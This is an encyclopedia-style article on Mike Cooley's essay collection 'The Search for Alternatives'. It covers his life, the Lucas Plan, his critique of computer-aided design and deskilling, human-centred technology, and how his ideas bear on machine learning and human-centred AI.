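# The Search for Alternatives: Liberating Human Imagination, a Mike Cooley Reader

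## The book, its author and the writings it gathers

*The Search for Alternatives: Liberating Human Imagination, a Mike Cooley Reader* is a collection of essays by Mike Cooley (1934–2020), an Irish engineer and trade unionist who wrote for half his life about how computers affect skilled work. Spokesman Books, a Nottingham publisher with many titles on trade unionism and workers' control, published it in 2020. The journalist John Palmer wrote the foreword, and Karamjit S. Gill, editor of the academic journal *AI & Society*, wrote the introduction. Cooley argued that employers were using computer systems to take judgement away from the people who did the work, and that engineers could design systems that let them keep it.

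Spokesman Books lists this collection, called the Reader from here on, under two titles. The publisher's newer page, *Liberating Human Imagination*, omits "The Search for Alternatives". Its older catalogue page, *The Lucas Plan*, gives the full title, the ISBN (978 0 85124 885 1), a price of £11.99 and a length of 202 pages. Both pages carry the same foreword, introduction and quotations, so they describe one book.

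The book's exact publication date is uncertain. Blackwell's listing of *The Search for Alternatives* (2020) gives 3 March 2020. *Professor, Mike Cooley, Architect as bee, academic genius dies* (Lowry, 2020), a blog post from the week of Cooley's death, reproduces an encyclopaedia entry that gives January. Cooley died on 4 September, so the book came out before his death on either date.

Readers of the essays need a few terms. Computer-aided design, Cooley's own trade, means drawing and calculating a product on a computer instead of at a drawing board. Cooley saw it as a new form of scientific management, the American engineer Frederick Taylor's method of splitting work into timed, prescribed steps and reserving the planning for managers. Deskilling is the loss of skill and discretion in a job when machines or procedures replace the worker's judgement. Tacit knowledge is what a skilled person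 can do but cannot fully state as rules. For example, a welder may know from the look of the metal when to stop but be unable to write down how to tell. A human-centred system, in Cooley's sense, is a technology designed to keep and extend its user's skill instead of replacing it.

### From Tuam to Lucas Aerospace

Cooley grew up in Tuam, County Galway, where he attended the Christian Brothers school. He and two friends wanted to learn technical drawing and metalwork at the technical school across the road. The Brothers resisted, then gave way to the parents and let the boys go once a week. According to The Irish Times' *Mike Cooley obituary*, Cooley remembered the Brothers' scorn and how they could not understand why "a smart boy would want to work with his hands". He later objected to the same division of hand from brain in factories and design offices.

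Cooley served his apprenticeship at the Tuam Sugar Factory under a Viennese machinist, Franz Kaplan, and worked there as a welder and fitter. Kaplan's wife Antonie taught him German, which led him to study mechanical engineering in Bremen and then to join an engineering firm in Zurich. He moved to London in 1957 to work for the aircraft maker de Havilland, and joined Lucas Aerospace as a design engineer in 1962. He had therefore worked in both manufacturing and design before computers reached the drawing office. In *Insulting Machines* (2013), he described the Tuam of the 1940s as a place of "unselfconscious artists/craftspeople" and contrasted their skill with the reduction of people to appendages of machines.

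His union career explains the earliest essays. Spokesman Books' author page, *Mike Cooley*, records that he was national president of the Designers' Union in 1971 and for many years a delegate to the Trades Union Congress, the federation of British unions. During the 1970s he chaired his local branch of TASS, the union for technical and supervisory staff. He helped found the committee of shop stewards (elected workplace representatives) that in 1976 produced the Lucas Plan, a proposal to avoid redundancies and replace arms work by making civilian products.

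Cooley also tested his argument academically, in a doctorate on the effects of computer-aided design on designers, which he completed at North East London Polytechnic in March 1981. SETU, the university in Waterford that holds his archive, quotes his hypothesis that the new systems would bring into design the same kinds of technical and occupational problems that technological change had already brought to skilled manual work. He concluded cautiously that the findings "tended to support the hypothesis" and that some of the problems of Taylor's way of organising work were "beginning to be evident" in design. This is much milder than his political writing. The caution counts in the study's favour, but it is still the work of a participant who had campaigned on the question for about ten years.

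Lucas dismissed Cooley in 1981. According to the entry that Lowry reproduces, the alleged grounds were excessive time spent on union business and on "concerns of society as a whole". That year Cooley also shared the Right Livelihood Award, often called the alternative Nobel Prize. He gave the money, $50,000 according to Spokesman Books, to the shop stewards' committee.

In 1982 Cooley and Ken Livingstone, the leader of the Greater London Council, founded the Greater London Enterprise Board, an agency that invested public money in London industry to create jobs. The council gave it around £30 million a year for its first two years. As the agency's director of technology, Cooley sat on the boards of several manufacturing companies. He had written in the 1970s as an employee contesting an employer's choice of equipment, but now he had a budget and some say over which technologies got built.

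Cooley was also founding chairman of *AI & Society*, the journal in which much of his later work appeared. SETU dates the journal's founding to 1983 and Lowry's entry dates it to 1987. Gill (2020) writes in *Prediction paradigm* that conferences on socially useful artificial intelligence started at Brighton in 1983 and led to the journal's foundation in 1986, which explains most of the discrepancy. The 1987 date is probably that of the first printed volume, since volume 21 came out in 2007. In *Architect or Bee?*, an editorial named after Cooley's best-known book, Gill (2016) credits him with shaping the journal throughout its first thirty years.

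### Which essays are in it

The fullest description of the book's contents is one sentence in the entry that Lowry copied. It describes a collection of previously published essays charting Cooley's work from 1972 to 2007. That period begins when Cooley was thirty-eight and ends well before his last publications, which include *Insulting Machines*.

Neither Spokesman nor Blackwell's prints a table of contents, and no full list of the essays seems to be publicly available. Spokesman names only one essay, "The Myth of the Moral Neutrality of Technology", and opens both of its pages for the book with a line from it: "we have become far too smart scientifically to survive much longer without wisdom". Publishers normally advertise a collection by quoting from it, so the essay is almost certainly in the Reader. Spokesman does not say when or where it was first published.

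The two end dates also suggest what the book might contain. In 1972 Cooley wrote a text on computer-aided design for his union, which would make a natural opening. The 2007 piece could be either of two that he published in that year's birthday issue of *AI & Society*. McCarty (2007), in *new publication*, a notice to an email list for humanities computing, lists them as a two-page preface and an article, "From judgment to calculation". The article seems more likely, since a preface to a journal issue would be an odd thing to reprint. In it, Cooley argues that people accept a process as scientific only if it is predictable, repeatable and quantifiable, a test that by definition excludes intuition and tacit knowledge. Professionals then come to depend on a machine's output and lose the ability to question it.

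There is some evidence that the article is in the book. In *Actionable ethics*, an editorial for the same journal, Gill (2022) cites the Reader when he writes that automation leaves people accepting "the calculation of the machine without judgement". The wording is very close to the article's title and thesis, but Gill could have been citing his own introduction.

The same editorial probably preserves the substance of another essay, because Gill restates at some length Cooley's case against "socially irresponsible" science, and the Reader is the only work of Cooley's in the editorial's references. Cooley grants that scientific knowledge has provided the material basis for a fuller and more dignified life, but denies that this justifies pressing on without asking what the knowledge does to society. He argues that anyone who wants to understand the abuse of science has to examine the scientific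 process itself and its part in a society's ideology. He concludes that the question is political and that scientists cannot settle it by searching their own consciences, so the wider public has to take part.

This fits the one title that Spokesman confirms. Cooley's position requires that some of the trouble arise before anyone misuses a technology, in the choice of what to investigate and build and in the methods that count as proper. If technology were morally neutral, only the people who misused it would be to blame, and there would be little reason to examine the science itself.

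The shorter pieces in the table, all from the period the Reader covers, give an idea of how different Cooley's audiences were. None of them is confirmed to be in the book.

| Year | Piece | First outing | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | Text on computer-aided design | His trade union | Draughtsmen and designers |
| 1989 | "Human-centred Systems" | Chapter in *Designing Human-centred Technology* | Engineers and computer scientists |
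| 1993 | "Skill and competence for the 21st century" | Conference in Galway | People who run workplace training |
| 2002 | "Stimulus points: making effective use of IT in health" | Workshop at Brighton and Sussex Medical School | Doctors and medical teachers |
| 2005 | "Re-Joyceing engineers" | *AI & Society* | Academics |
| 2007 | "From judgment to calculation" | *AI & Society* | Academics |

He also wrote for newspapers and weeklies, including the *Guardian*, the *Listener* and the *New Statesman*. Spokesman Books credits him with over forty scientific papers and eleven books, while the entry in Lowry's post gives over a hundred papers and fifteen books. On either count, a 202-page volume can hold only a small part of his output. The listings name no editor apart from Cooley and do not explain how the writings were selected.

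### The foreword and the introduction

Spokesman prints a passage from each. Palmer, who later wrote Cooley's obituary for the *Guardian*, sees a "striking parallel" between Cooley's analysis and the youth-led climate movement, which was at its height in the months before publication. He reports that Cooley welcomed the movement, and he expects a sustainable world economy to reflect Cooley's values. The passage does not suggest that the young campaigners had read Cooley, and Palmer's forecast about the economy is a hope.

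Gill presents the book as a history that helps explain the present, saying that Cooley's insights into how digital technology developed help readers understand machine intelligence and automation. He identifies the misuse of technology as Cooley's main concern and describes its result as "a frantic work tempo for some and the dole queue for others". People often make these two complaints separately, but the same equipment can speed up the work of those who keep their jobs and remove the jobs of everyone else. A union that bargains only over redundancies therefore leaves the pace of work unaddressed.

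Gill adds that human ingenuity produced all this technical change, from its early stages to artificial intelligence, while society "tends to fail to keep pace". He evidently thought the sentence important, since he used it again almost word for word in the 2022 editorial. But it fits a little awkwardly with Cooley's own view, because it implies that technology follows a fixed course and society has to catch up. In a remark that Gill quotes with approval, Cooley said that the future is not like a coastline waiting for somebody to discover it, because people have yet to build it. On that view, a society that dislikes the direction of its technology should change the technology rather than adapt to it faster.

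Gill had worked alongside Cooley since the 1980s, and Palmer's passage is warm throughout. Readers should expect advocacy from both.

### The two companion volumes

SETU treats the Reader as the third part of a trilogy. The first is *Architect or Bee?*, which Cooley's wife Shirley compiled and published in 1980 and Spokesman reissued in 2016. It is a critique of the computerisation of engineering work, and its title comes from Karl Marx's remark that even the worst architect differs from the best bee, because the architect imagines the building before constructing it. The second, *Delinquent Genius: The Strange Affair of Man and His Technology*, came out in 2018 and attacks the belief that science always yields a single best way of doing things. Cooley had written it long before, in 2008 according to Spokesman Books or in 1992 according to the entry in Lowry's post.

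The trilogy follows the order in which Spokesman issued the books, not the order in which Cooley wrote them. The oldest essays in the Reader are eight years older than *Architect or Bee?* and predate the Lucas Plan. Cooley was then a union officer trying to work out what the new machines in the drawing office would do to his members.

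## How computers take skill out of work, and what they cannot capture

Cooley expected employers to break up skilled jobs in the drawing office, as they had been doing in the machine shop for most of the century. Cooley (1975), in *Computer Aided Design*, was already attacking the promise that automation would take over dull work and free people for creative work, and he blamed the salesmen of expensive equipment for that belief. *Human Centred Systems* (Cooley, 1987), an article in the first volume of *AI & Society*, gives the clearest short version of his argument. No listing confirms that the Reader includes it, but it dates from the years that the book covers and draws on his 1972 text for the union.

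### How a skilled job comes apart

Taylor's method starts by dividing the job, and Taylor warned that any improvement a worker made on management's instructions was "fatal to success". Cooley points out that the method at first gave office staff more to think about, because planning moved from the workshop to the office. For about seventy years the design office was a refuge, where people worked hard because the job interested them and they saw it through from start to finish.

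Cooley did not expect the refuge to last. Science had once been a gentleman's hobby, but industry had made it part of production, so scientists and designers were becoming workers like any others. Charles Babbage, the nineteenth-century English mathematician who designed mechanical computers, had already written that the division of labour works as well for mental operations as for mechanical ones. In *Computerization Taylor's Latest Disguise*, Cooley (1980) called the computer a "Trojan Horse for Taylorism" because a firm that buys it to speed up drawing also brings in a new way of controlling designers.

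The computer lets an employer go further than Taylor could, by putting part of the designer's judgement into a program. Cooley's example is HARNESS, a software package for architects that treats a building as a communication route, in effect a corridor, and stores a set of ready-made architectural elements. On a screen, the architect can arrange only these elements along the route. Somebody else has already decided what kinds of element a building can have and what form they take. Cooley compares the job to playing with a sophisticated Lego set and says it reduces architects to "bee-like behaviour", a reference to Marx's comparison of bees with architects, in which only the architect imagines the structure before building it.

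The machine then sets the pace of the work. A designer at a drawing board had to stop and calculate. A computer returns the numbers almost at once, so the designer has little time between the decisions that depend on them and tries to keep up.

The cost of the equipment adds to the pressure, because employers want it in continuous use. A terminal costs a firm roughly the same whether people use it for eight hours a day or sixteen, so a second shift halves the capital cost of each hour's work. Factories had long run shifts for this reason, and employers had the same incentive in design offices full of costly terminals. But high costs also slowed the spread of the machines. *Computer Aided Design in Great Britain and the Federal Republic of Germany* (Rader and Wingert, 1981) draws on interviews that two German researchers held with British specialists in December 1979, with Cooley's help in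 making contacts. Two of the people they met in Manchester expected cost and technical problems to hold back new technology far more than most forecasts allowed. The claim that costly equipment must be kept in use is the part of Cooley's argument that has aged worst, because once a design workstation cost much less than its user's salary, an idle machine was no longer a serious expense.

Finally, the designer's knowledge loses its value sooner. Skill in operating one package is useful only while that package is in use, whereas someone who has learned to design buildings can take the skill to any employer. Cooley reports that some local authority architects told a British Computer Society meeting about colleagues who had used systems like HARNESS for two or three years and then found it extremely difficult to get normal design work, because prospective employers regarded them as deskilled.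 This is hearsay about an unstated number of people, and the employers may have been wrong about what the architects could still do.

### Leaving the creative part to people

The usual defence of computer-aided design was that people are slow, inconsistent and creative while computers are fast, consistent and uncreative, so each should do what it does best. Cooley more or less accepts the description but rejects the conclusion. That division requires separating the creative parts of designing from the rest, which he considers a Taylorist idea in itself. He also doubts that anyone can do it. Even if a firm could list the routine steps, it could not predict when during those steps the designer would need to make a judgement.

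For example, an engineer who works out the loads on a bracket by hand may notice halfway through that one bolt carries nearly all the weight, and change the design immediately. If a computer does the calculation and delivers only the final figures, the engineer may never think of that change, because the idea comes from doing work that seems routine.

Lawson (2002) notes in *CAD and Creativity*, however, that many artists believe the computer has given them creative opportunities they would not otherwise have had. He says this requires a program that offers new possibilities instead of copying existing ones, and a user who can create in that medium. HARNESS fails the first requirement because it offers fewer possibilities than a pencil does. A program that let an architect try out shapes too laborious to draw by hand would meet it. On Lawson's account, then, the damage depends a good deal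 on the program.

Cooley half concedes this. He agrees with Arthur Llewellyn, a former director of the Computer Aided Design Centre in Cambridge, that computers should be tools for improving designers' ability to do creative work, and complains only that industry seldom uses them that way. He also calls for research into whether the problems are inherent in how firms introduce the systems or come from misuse. This request is odd from someone who held that technology is never neutral, and it means that in 1987, as in his cautious doctoral thesis six years earlier, he did not think the matter was proved.

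### Two figures for the strain of working at a screen

Cooley supports his claim about pace with two numbers that deserve a closer look. In certain kinds of mechanical engineering design, he writes, the computer forces up the rate of decision-making by "approximately 1900", which presumably means per cent. An increase of 1,900 per cent is a twentyfold one, so a designer who used to make a decision every ten minutes would have to make one every thirty seconds. (If 1,900 were a multiple, a decision every half hour would become about one a second, which nobody could manage.)

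The figure comes from an examination by the AUEW, the engineering union that included Cooley's own section, TASS. Cooley cites no report and does not explain how the investigators counted decisions. He writes that they found "instances" of this rate, which suggests striking cases rather than an average. Unions had good reason to collect such cases, but readers cannot tell from this figure how fast a typical designer had to work.

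The other number concerns fatigue. Cooley says experiments have shown that an engineer's design efficiency at a visual display unit drops by 30–40 per cent in the first hour and by 70–80 per cent in the second. He credits a paper by "Bernholz" at a conference in Eindhoven. *Computer-aided design*, edited by Vlietstra and Wielinga (1973), is evidently the proceedings of that conference, which took place in October 1972. "Bernholz" is probably Allen Bernholtz, who taught architecture and computer technology at Harvard. *Computer-Augmented Design* (Bernholtz and Bierstone, 1966) described an early computer project in architecture.

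The figure does seem to come from an experiment, but Cooley does not give the number of participants, describe the task or define design efficiency. He also does not say whether anyone did the same work at a drawing board for comparison, though people tire there too. The result is hard to believe as a general rule. An engineer who had lost three quarters of his efficiency by the end of the second hour would be of little use for the rest of the day, and firms would probably have stopped buying the equipment. The surrounding argument is that screens destroy creativity, but the figure measures efficiency, so it cannot support that claim.

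Aalto University's *Designers find better solutions with computer assistance but sacrifice creative touch* describes a 2022 experiment that compared designers working alone with designers using an optimiser, a program that searches for good solutions. Those with the optimiser produced better designs and reported less mental demand and effort, but they scored lower on expressiveness, agency and ownership. If that result is typical, Cooley was wrong to expect today's tools to exhaust designers, but right that designers would feel less in charge of the work.

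### What the rules leave out

Cooley's argument about tacit knowledge starts from the point that people acquire a skill by doing the work. Rader and Wingert report a useful account of what people acquire this way, which they heard from Howard Rosenbrock, a Manchester control engineer whose work Cooley admired. Rosenbrock told them that a designer's decisions draw on many considerations that the designer cannot recall at will and that come to mind only in situations where they matter. Interviewing designers will therefore not reveal everything they know, because an interview does not put them in those situations.

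Cooley pictures an expert's knowledge as a core of facts and rules, which a program can hold, surrounded by a larger area of tacit knowledge, rules of thumb, intuition and imagination. He says this outer area "cannot or should not" be turned into rules.

Cooley's engineering example is turning, which means shaping a spinning piece of metal with a cutting tool on a lathe. On a manual lathe, the turner chooses the depth of the cut and the speed of the tool, and adjusts both by the sound, the feel of the handles and the look of the metal coming off. On a numerically controlled lathe, a part programmer decides in advance how to machine the piece. The programmer defines its points, lines and surfaces in a special language, describes the tool's movements with a restricted set of commands and converts the result into a tape that drives the machine. Cooley sees this as an attempt to build into the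 machine the intelligence a skilled worker would have used.

But the language covers only geometry and movement. If a casting turns out harder than usual, a turner at a manual lathe would feel it and ease off, while a machine running from tape keeps cutting as programmed. The person who now loads the tapes gets no practice at cutting, so never learns how a good cut sounds. Cooley mentions a 1979 report from the trade magazine *American Machinist* that the ideal worker for such machines had a mental age of twelve. He thought a lathe could take its instructions from the turner's hand movements instead of from a written program.

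The loss of practice matters most when the computer's answer is wrong. In "From judgment to calculation", Cooley repeats a saying that the people who use computers best know roughly what the answer will be before the calculation. An engineer who has sized dozens of shafts and expects one about 40 millimetres thick will stop at an answer of 400 and look for the misplaced decimal point. Someone who has only ever typed in the loads has nothing to compare the answer with. Cooley thought professionals who accept this position could be abdicating their responsibility.

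Programs also contain choices that their users never see. Invention & Technology's *How Engineers Lose Touch* quotes the remark that a computer model is "just a set of arbitrary rules, chosen by programmers", who can make it more faithful to reality or easier to handle. So an answer can be wrong even when the engineer has entered everything correctly. System designers tend to treat human decisions as a source of uncertainty and remove as many as they can. Cooley replies that people's ability to handle uncertainty helps make a system robust.

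### Machines that learn from examples

The programs Cooley had in mind could follow only rules that somebody had written. His claim that computers "cannot" capture tacit knowledge therefore needs two premises, that people cannot state everything they know and that a computer can do only what somebody has stated. Machine learning has overturned the second premise. A neural network starts with no rules for its task. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers inside it until its outputs match examples that people have produced, and nobody has to explain how those people did it.

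Driving is the standard example of a skill that computers were thought unable to capture. Lowney (2026), in *The Rise of the Machine*, recalls that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a founding board member of Cooley's journal, claimed computers could never drive cars because driving relies on human skills that nobody can lay out as explicit instructions. The sociologist Harry Collins thought the limit was the tacit knowledge that people share as members of a society, but he also predicted that computers would never drive. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several cities. Dreyfus may well have been right that nobody can write down the instructions for driving, but building a driverless car turned out not to require them.

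The premise about people has held up well. The engineers who train a network usually cannot state the rules it follows either, which makes Cooley's worry about errors more serious. An architect who distrusted HARNESS could at least check its list of elements for what was missing. A neural network has no such list, so its users depend even more on their own idea of a reasonable answer.

Learning from examples also removes a protection skilled workers used to have. Employers could once automate only what workers could explain, so the rest of the skill stayed with the worker. Now a firm can record what its best people do and train a system on the recordings. Gill describes Cooley's warning against turning human knowledge and experience into data. That warning applies better to these systems than to a lathe tape, because the tape held only what a programmer could put into words.

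Cooley's "should not" is a claim about who ought to control the work. STEPS Centre's *Answers on a postcard* quotes a passage from *Delinquent Genius* in which he complains that scientific design excludes, above all, "the intentionality and purpose of the user". Even if a system copied a turner's every cut, the question of who decides what to make and how to make it would still be open. Progress in machine learning can neither refute nor support Cooley's claim, so he has to argue for it on moral and political grounds.

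### Whether skills fade anyway

The claim about deskilling depends only on people no longer practising their skills, not on any limit to what computers can do. People are likely to stop practising sooner if the machine is good at the job.

Some of the most direct evidence comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI software to mark suspicious growths on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. They compared examinations done without the software in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. The share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 per cent to 22.4 per cent.

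Each of these doctors had already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so poor training cannot explain the drop, but other factors might. The study had no control group of doctors who never used the software, and the centres carried out many more examinations in the later period, so some doctors may have been tired or rushed. The study is fairly good evidence that a skill can weaken within months, but much weaker evidence for the size of the effect.

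Cooley's explanation hardly applies to this case, because the doctors still did the whole examination and the software only pointed things out. If the software caused the drop, then having help available was enough, even though nobody divided up the job or prescribed its steps. Deskilling would then be a wider problem than Cooley described, and a considerate employer could cause it by accident.

The evidence on designers is thinner. According to research summarised by Mehta (2026) in *The Impact of AI Assisted Tools on Design Thinking and Skills*, people who use AI for writing, coding and medical diagnosis perform better at first, but their more advanced skills then suffer. Ramalingam, Hunter and Drew, in *The Centaur and the Minotaur*, warn that junior designers are losing the early work that would develop their judgement. This is Cooley's point about learning by doing, applied to people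 who have not yet acquired the skill. Their loss may prove more serious than that of the Polish doctors, who could presumably recover their skills with practice, but it will take years to measure.

How much this loss of skill matters depends on how often people have to work without the system or overrule it. Few people mind that calculators have made them worse at long division, because calculators are nearly always to hand and almost never wrong. AI systems make mistakes more often, and somebody has to catch them. Ramalingam and colleagues recommend that designers form their own judgement before they see the AI's output. This uses up some of the time the system was supposed to save, but it keeps designers in practice and gives them a rough answer to check the AI's against.

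## Designing technology around human skill

Cooley objected to HARNESS and the tape-driven lathe because somebody else had already made the user's decisions. He thought engineers could have designed both differently. This constructive half of his argument rests on the claim that technology is not morally neutral, which appears in the title of the only essay Spokesman names, "The Myth of the Moral Neutrality of Technology". dblp's *AI & Society, Volume 9, 1995* lists the essay in the journal's first issue of that year. By then Cooley had been arguing the point in public for at least fourteen years.

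### Whose choices a machine carries

In *Acceptance speech*, his address on receiving the Right Livelihood Award in 1981, Cooley said that people made science and technology and can change them, unlike the sun or the stars. He began with the gap between what technology could do and what it does. Engineers could aim a missile at another continent with an accuracy of a few millimetres, he said, while blind people still stumbled across roads much as they had in medieval times. The figure is a wild exaggeration, but his argument doesn't depend on it, because governments had paid for decades of work on missile guidance and nobody had spent anything comparable on helping blind people find their way.

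By the same reasoning, Cooley argued that no single design is best, using the car engine as an example. He said an ordinary engine is about four times bigger than necessary because it has to get the car moving from a standstill, and that manufacturers expect to sell the owner a new car within a few years. He and his colleagues designed an alternative that combined a small engine with an electric motor, using bolted construction and larger bearings so that a mechanic could keep it running for about twenty years. According to a report he cited from the Battelle Institute in Geneva, cars built to last that long would create 65 per cent more work, much of it in diagnosis and repair. A manufacturer that depends on selling replacements and a driver who doesn't want to buy them will prefer different engines, so calculating which is better requires first deciding whose costs to count.

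The usual objection is that tools can be used equally well for good and bad ends. In *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, Miller gives the example of a knife, which someone can use to murder an innocent person or to peel an apple for a starving one. Miller reports that philosophers of technology now widely reject this view, but says it is still unclear whether talk of values in technology is more than a figure of speech.

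Cooley's examples suggest that a machine's design can shape the operator's work regardless of what the machine is used to make, though this applies better to lathes than to knives. A tape-driven lathe is as neutral as a knife in that it can cut parts for a wheelchair or a missile. But in either case, its design leaves the operator to load a tape and watch. An employer could soften this effect by teaching operators to write the tapes, so the way firms use the machine is also partly to blame.

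The plans of Cooley's own colleagues also lend the objection some support. They wanted to make kidney machines with equipment that Lucas had bought for aircraft parts, which was possible only because the equipment could make different products. The defensible claim is therefore narrower than the essay's title. General-purpose machinery leaves open what a factory produces, but the way its controls work largely determines who does the thinking.

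### Two ways to program a lathe

Designing a human-centred system starts with accepting the user's skill and tacit knowledge as valid. Cooley contrasted this with ordinary systems by drawing on Rosenbrock, who saw two paths for computer-aided design. Engineers could give designers better techniques for exercising their existing skill, or they could break the design process down into "a sequence of simple choices" that somebody with less training could make. Rosenbrock called the kind of system the second path produces "a loss of nerve".

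The difference is clearest in lathe work, because both designs use a computer and produce the same part. Cooley preferred what he called analogic part programming to written commands from a programmer in an office. The turner sees a moving picture of the machine's whole working area, including the workpiece, its clamps and the cutting tool, and "machines" the part on the screen with a crank or joystick. The computer records the movements, and the lathe repeats them on real metal.

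| | Programmed in an office | Programmed by the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Who plans the cut | A part programmer | The turner |
| How the instructions go in | Written commands for points, lines and surfaces | Hand movements on a crank or joystick |
| What the turner does | Loads the tape and watches | Works out the cut and makes it on screen |
| What the turner has to know | How to run the machine | How to turn metal |

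This system passes Cooley's test because the turner must still know how to turn. But it keeps less of the skill than he implies, since a turner who worked only at the display would plan cuts without hearing or feeling them. The system would also need to let the turner adjust the real cut.

In his speech, Cooley described a related design. He and his colleagues had divided the turner's intelligence into 180 "sub-sets" and found a way to integrate them, leaving the worker to judge such things as the rigidity of the set-up. This seems odd given his distrust of attempts to itemise a skill, but presumably he would have said that it matters who uses the list. Taylor's engineers listed a worker's movements so that managers could prescribe them, whereas the designers here used their list to decide what to leave to the worker.

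### The Lucas Plan

The shop stewards at Lucas Aerospace applied the argument to a whole company. The division employed about 18,000 people at seventeen plants, and the stewards' committee linked its engineers with manual workers. Their first fight was over a London plant with about 1,500 workers, which Lucas said in 1972 it would close. The workers occupied the plant, but they demanded only the right to keep making the same products in the same way. By the sixth weekend morale was so low that they left the building empty, and the company had the roof torn off and removed the machinery. One worker then asked why they could not use their skills for the community as a whole.

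*Socially Useful Production* (Smith, Fressoli and colleagues, 2023) dates the resulting plan to January 1976 and describes it as a response to management's announcement of thousands of job cuts. By Cooley's account, the stewards first wrote to 180 outside experts and got something useful from three. They then sent their own members a questionnaire that asked them to think as consumers as well as producers. Members could build a model instead of writing if they preferred. Within six weeks, the stewards were receiving many ideas. They arranged about 150 proposals in six volumes.

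The proposals varied widely in difficulty. One was a kidney machine small enough for the patient to wear like a rucksack. Another was a bus that could also run on railway lines, and the stewards built a working prototype from an old coach. The hobcart, a small vehicle for children with spina bifida, was among the simplest. Its designer, an aerospace systems engineer, had to make a clay mould of a child's back, and Cooley reports that meeting the child meant more to the designer than all his defence work.

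The designers also used the bus to try a different method, asking a skilled worker how thick the axle should be instead of calculating it. The worker said 35 millimetres, and the axle worked. Cooley took this to show that tacit knowledge could open design to people without mathematics. But the test was weak, because axles tend to fail through cracks that grow over years of use, and a prototype on a short run would not reveal them. Asking the worker first and then checking the answer by calculation would have used both kinds of knowledge.

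Lucas's management rejected the plan. According to Right Livelihood's profile of Cooley, most of the plan's technical ideas later proved viable and went into production, though often with less attention to their social usefulness.

### London, Manchester and Scandinavia

At the Greater London Enterprise Board, Cooley set up the Technology Networks, community workshops where local groups worked with universities and polytechnics on products that might support a small business or a cooperative. *GLEB Technology Networks book advertisement, New Scientist, 9 Feb 1984* (2014) mentions tensions within the networks over their social purpose, ways of producing knowledge and political economy. Such tensions could arise because the product a neighbourhood most needs may not be one that can sustain a small firm.

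Most of the surviving figures come from Cooley's admirers. Right Livelihood credits his London Business Village with about 1,500 new jobs. It also says that the Product Bank he helped found listed 5,000 products and services for licensing and handled about 500 contracts a month. That would average more than one contract per item each year, so the figure may include enquiries as well as signed licences. Parliament abolished the Greater London Council in 1986, and according to the entry that Lowry copied, the board then became independent.

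At Manchester, Rosenbrock built a computer-aided design system for control engineers, who design such things as autopilots. It drew graphs from which the designer could judge whether a system was stable, how fast it responded and how much a disturbance would upset it. Cooley notes that when the performance was poor, the designer could also get ideas from the graphs for improving it. The designer still made the decision, as engineers had when they drew such graphs by hand. Rosenbrock also led a project on computer-aided manufacturing that aimed to let lathe operators do the programming at the machine. *Designing Human-centred Technology*, the 1989 book with a chapter by Cooley, describes that project.

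A larger attempt followed, funded by ESPRIT, the European Community's research programme in information technology. Project 1217 had nine partners in three countries and aimed to design what Cooley called the world's first human-centred computer-integrated manufacturing system. Danish teams worked on the design software, German partners on production planning and British partners on manufacturing, while the London board coordinated the project. Right Livelihood says the project produced such a system but does not mention any factories buying it.

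In Scandinavia, unions were involved from the start. In the UTOPIA project, from 1981 to 1985, Nordic graphic workers' unions worked with researchers in Sweden and Denmark to design computer tools for laying out newspaper pages. The researchers built mock-ups from cheap materials so that typographers could act out their work and criticise a design before anyone programmed it. These methods outlasted the software and became part of what is now called participatory design. According to a history of the movement quoted by the STEPS Centre, participatory design spread in forms that suited capital rather than labour. For example, a firm can decide without consulting its staff that a system will replace half of them, and then ask them how the screen should look.

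### Blocked or uncompetitive?

Cooley thought owners had blocked these projects. His best evidence was a heat pump driven by a gas engine, which Lucas refused to make, saying it did not fit the company's product range and would not be profitable. Cooley said the stewards then intercepted a secret company report that put the European Community market at about £1 billion by 1986. He concluded that Lucas turned the product down because accepting it would have meant admitting that workers could say what the company should make.

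If the report said what Cooley claimed, it weakens Lucas's explanation without disproving it, because a large market can still be a bad one for a company with no experience of selling heating to households. The hobcart, which Lucas also refused, is even weaker evidence. A prison for young offenders eventually made about 500 of them, but that would have been a trivial order for a company with more than 100,000 employees. The rejection of the whole plan is more suspicious. At least a few of the 150 proposals should have been worth a trial, especially if other firms later made most of them.

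The evidence that the products could not compete is also thin, and the most direct evidence is Lucas's own statement. Cooley's case for public money lends the claim some support, because it suggests that he expected some of these products to need a subsidy. That would not have embarrassed him, since socially useful production means choosing goods by need, and some people in need have little money. He reckoned that an unemployed worker with a family cost the state about 60 per cent of the average industrial wage in benefits and 40 per cent in lost revenue, so the government could pay the whole wage instead at no extra cost. The calculation leaves out materials and machinery, and it holds only if the worker would not have found another job.

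For machine tools the two explanations are hard to separate, because a firm that can run a lathe with a less skilled worker both saves on wages and gains control. Cooley wrote in 1987 that large corporations and funding bodies had shown no enthusiasm for operator programming, and called this "an entirely political judgement". Yet he announced the ESPRIT project in the same article, so at least one funding body was interested. He also gave no figures for the cost or output of the two kinds of lathe. Part of his design did reach the market once computers became cheap. Manufacturers sold lathes that an operator could program at the machine through on-screen prompts, although employers did not have to let operators do the programming.

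Adrian Smith's *Socially Useful Production* (2014), a history of the movement, concludes that the more powerful political and economic forces behind neoliberalism eventually overwhelmed it. Smith also calls the movement an "unusual and uneasy combination" of trade unionists and newer social movements, which suggests that it had weaknesses of its own. His conclusion best fits London, where the government abolished the council that paid for the work. It explains less about the lathes. To judge those, somebody would have had to measure whether they made good parts at a reasonable price.

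### Cooley's test and human-centred AI

The phrase "human-centred" has caught on far more than the machines did. Ryan (2024), in *We're only human after all*, found 1,657 publications mentioning human-centred AI, most of them since 2019, and at least 27 universities with a centre or laboratory promoting it. He traces the ideas behind human-centred AI to the American computer pioneers J. C. R. Licklider and Douglas Engelbart and to the design tradition that starts from users' needs.

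Guest (2026), in *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?*, finds four themes in current definitions of the term: supporting human skills without displacing them or violating people's rights, building in values such as transparency, using human performance as a benchmark, and studying AI systems with the methods of psychology. Only the first resembles Cooley's test, since a system could satisfy the other three while its users forgot how to do their jobs.

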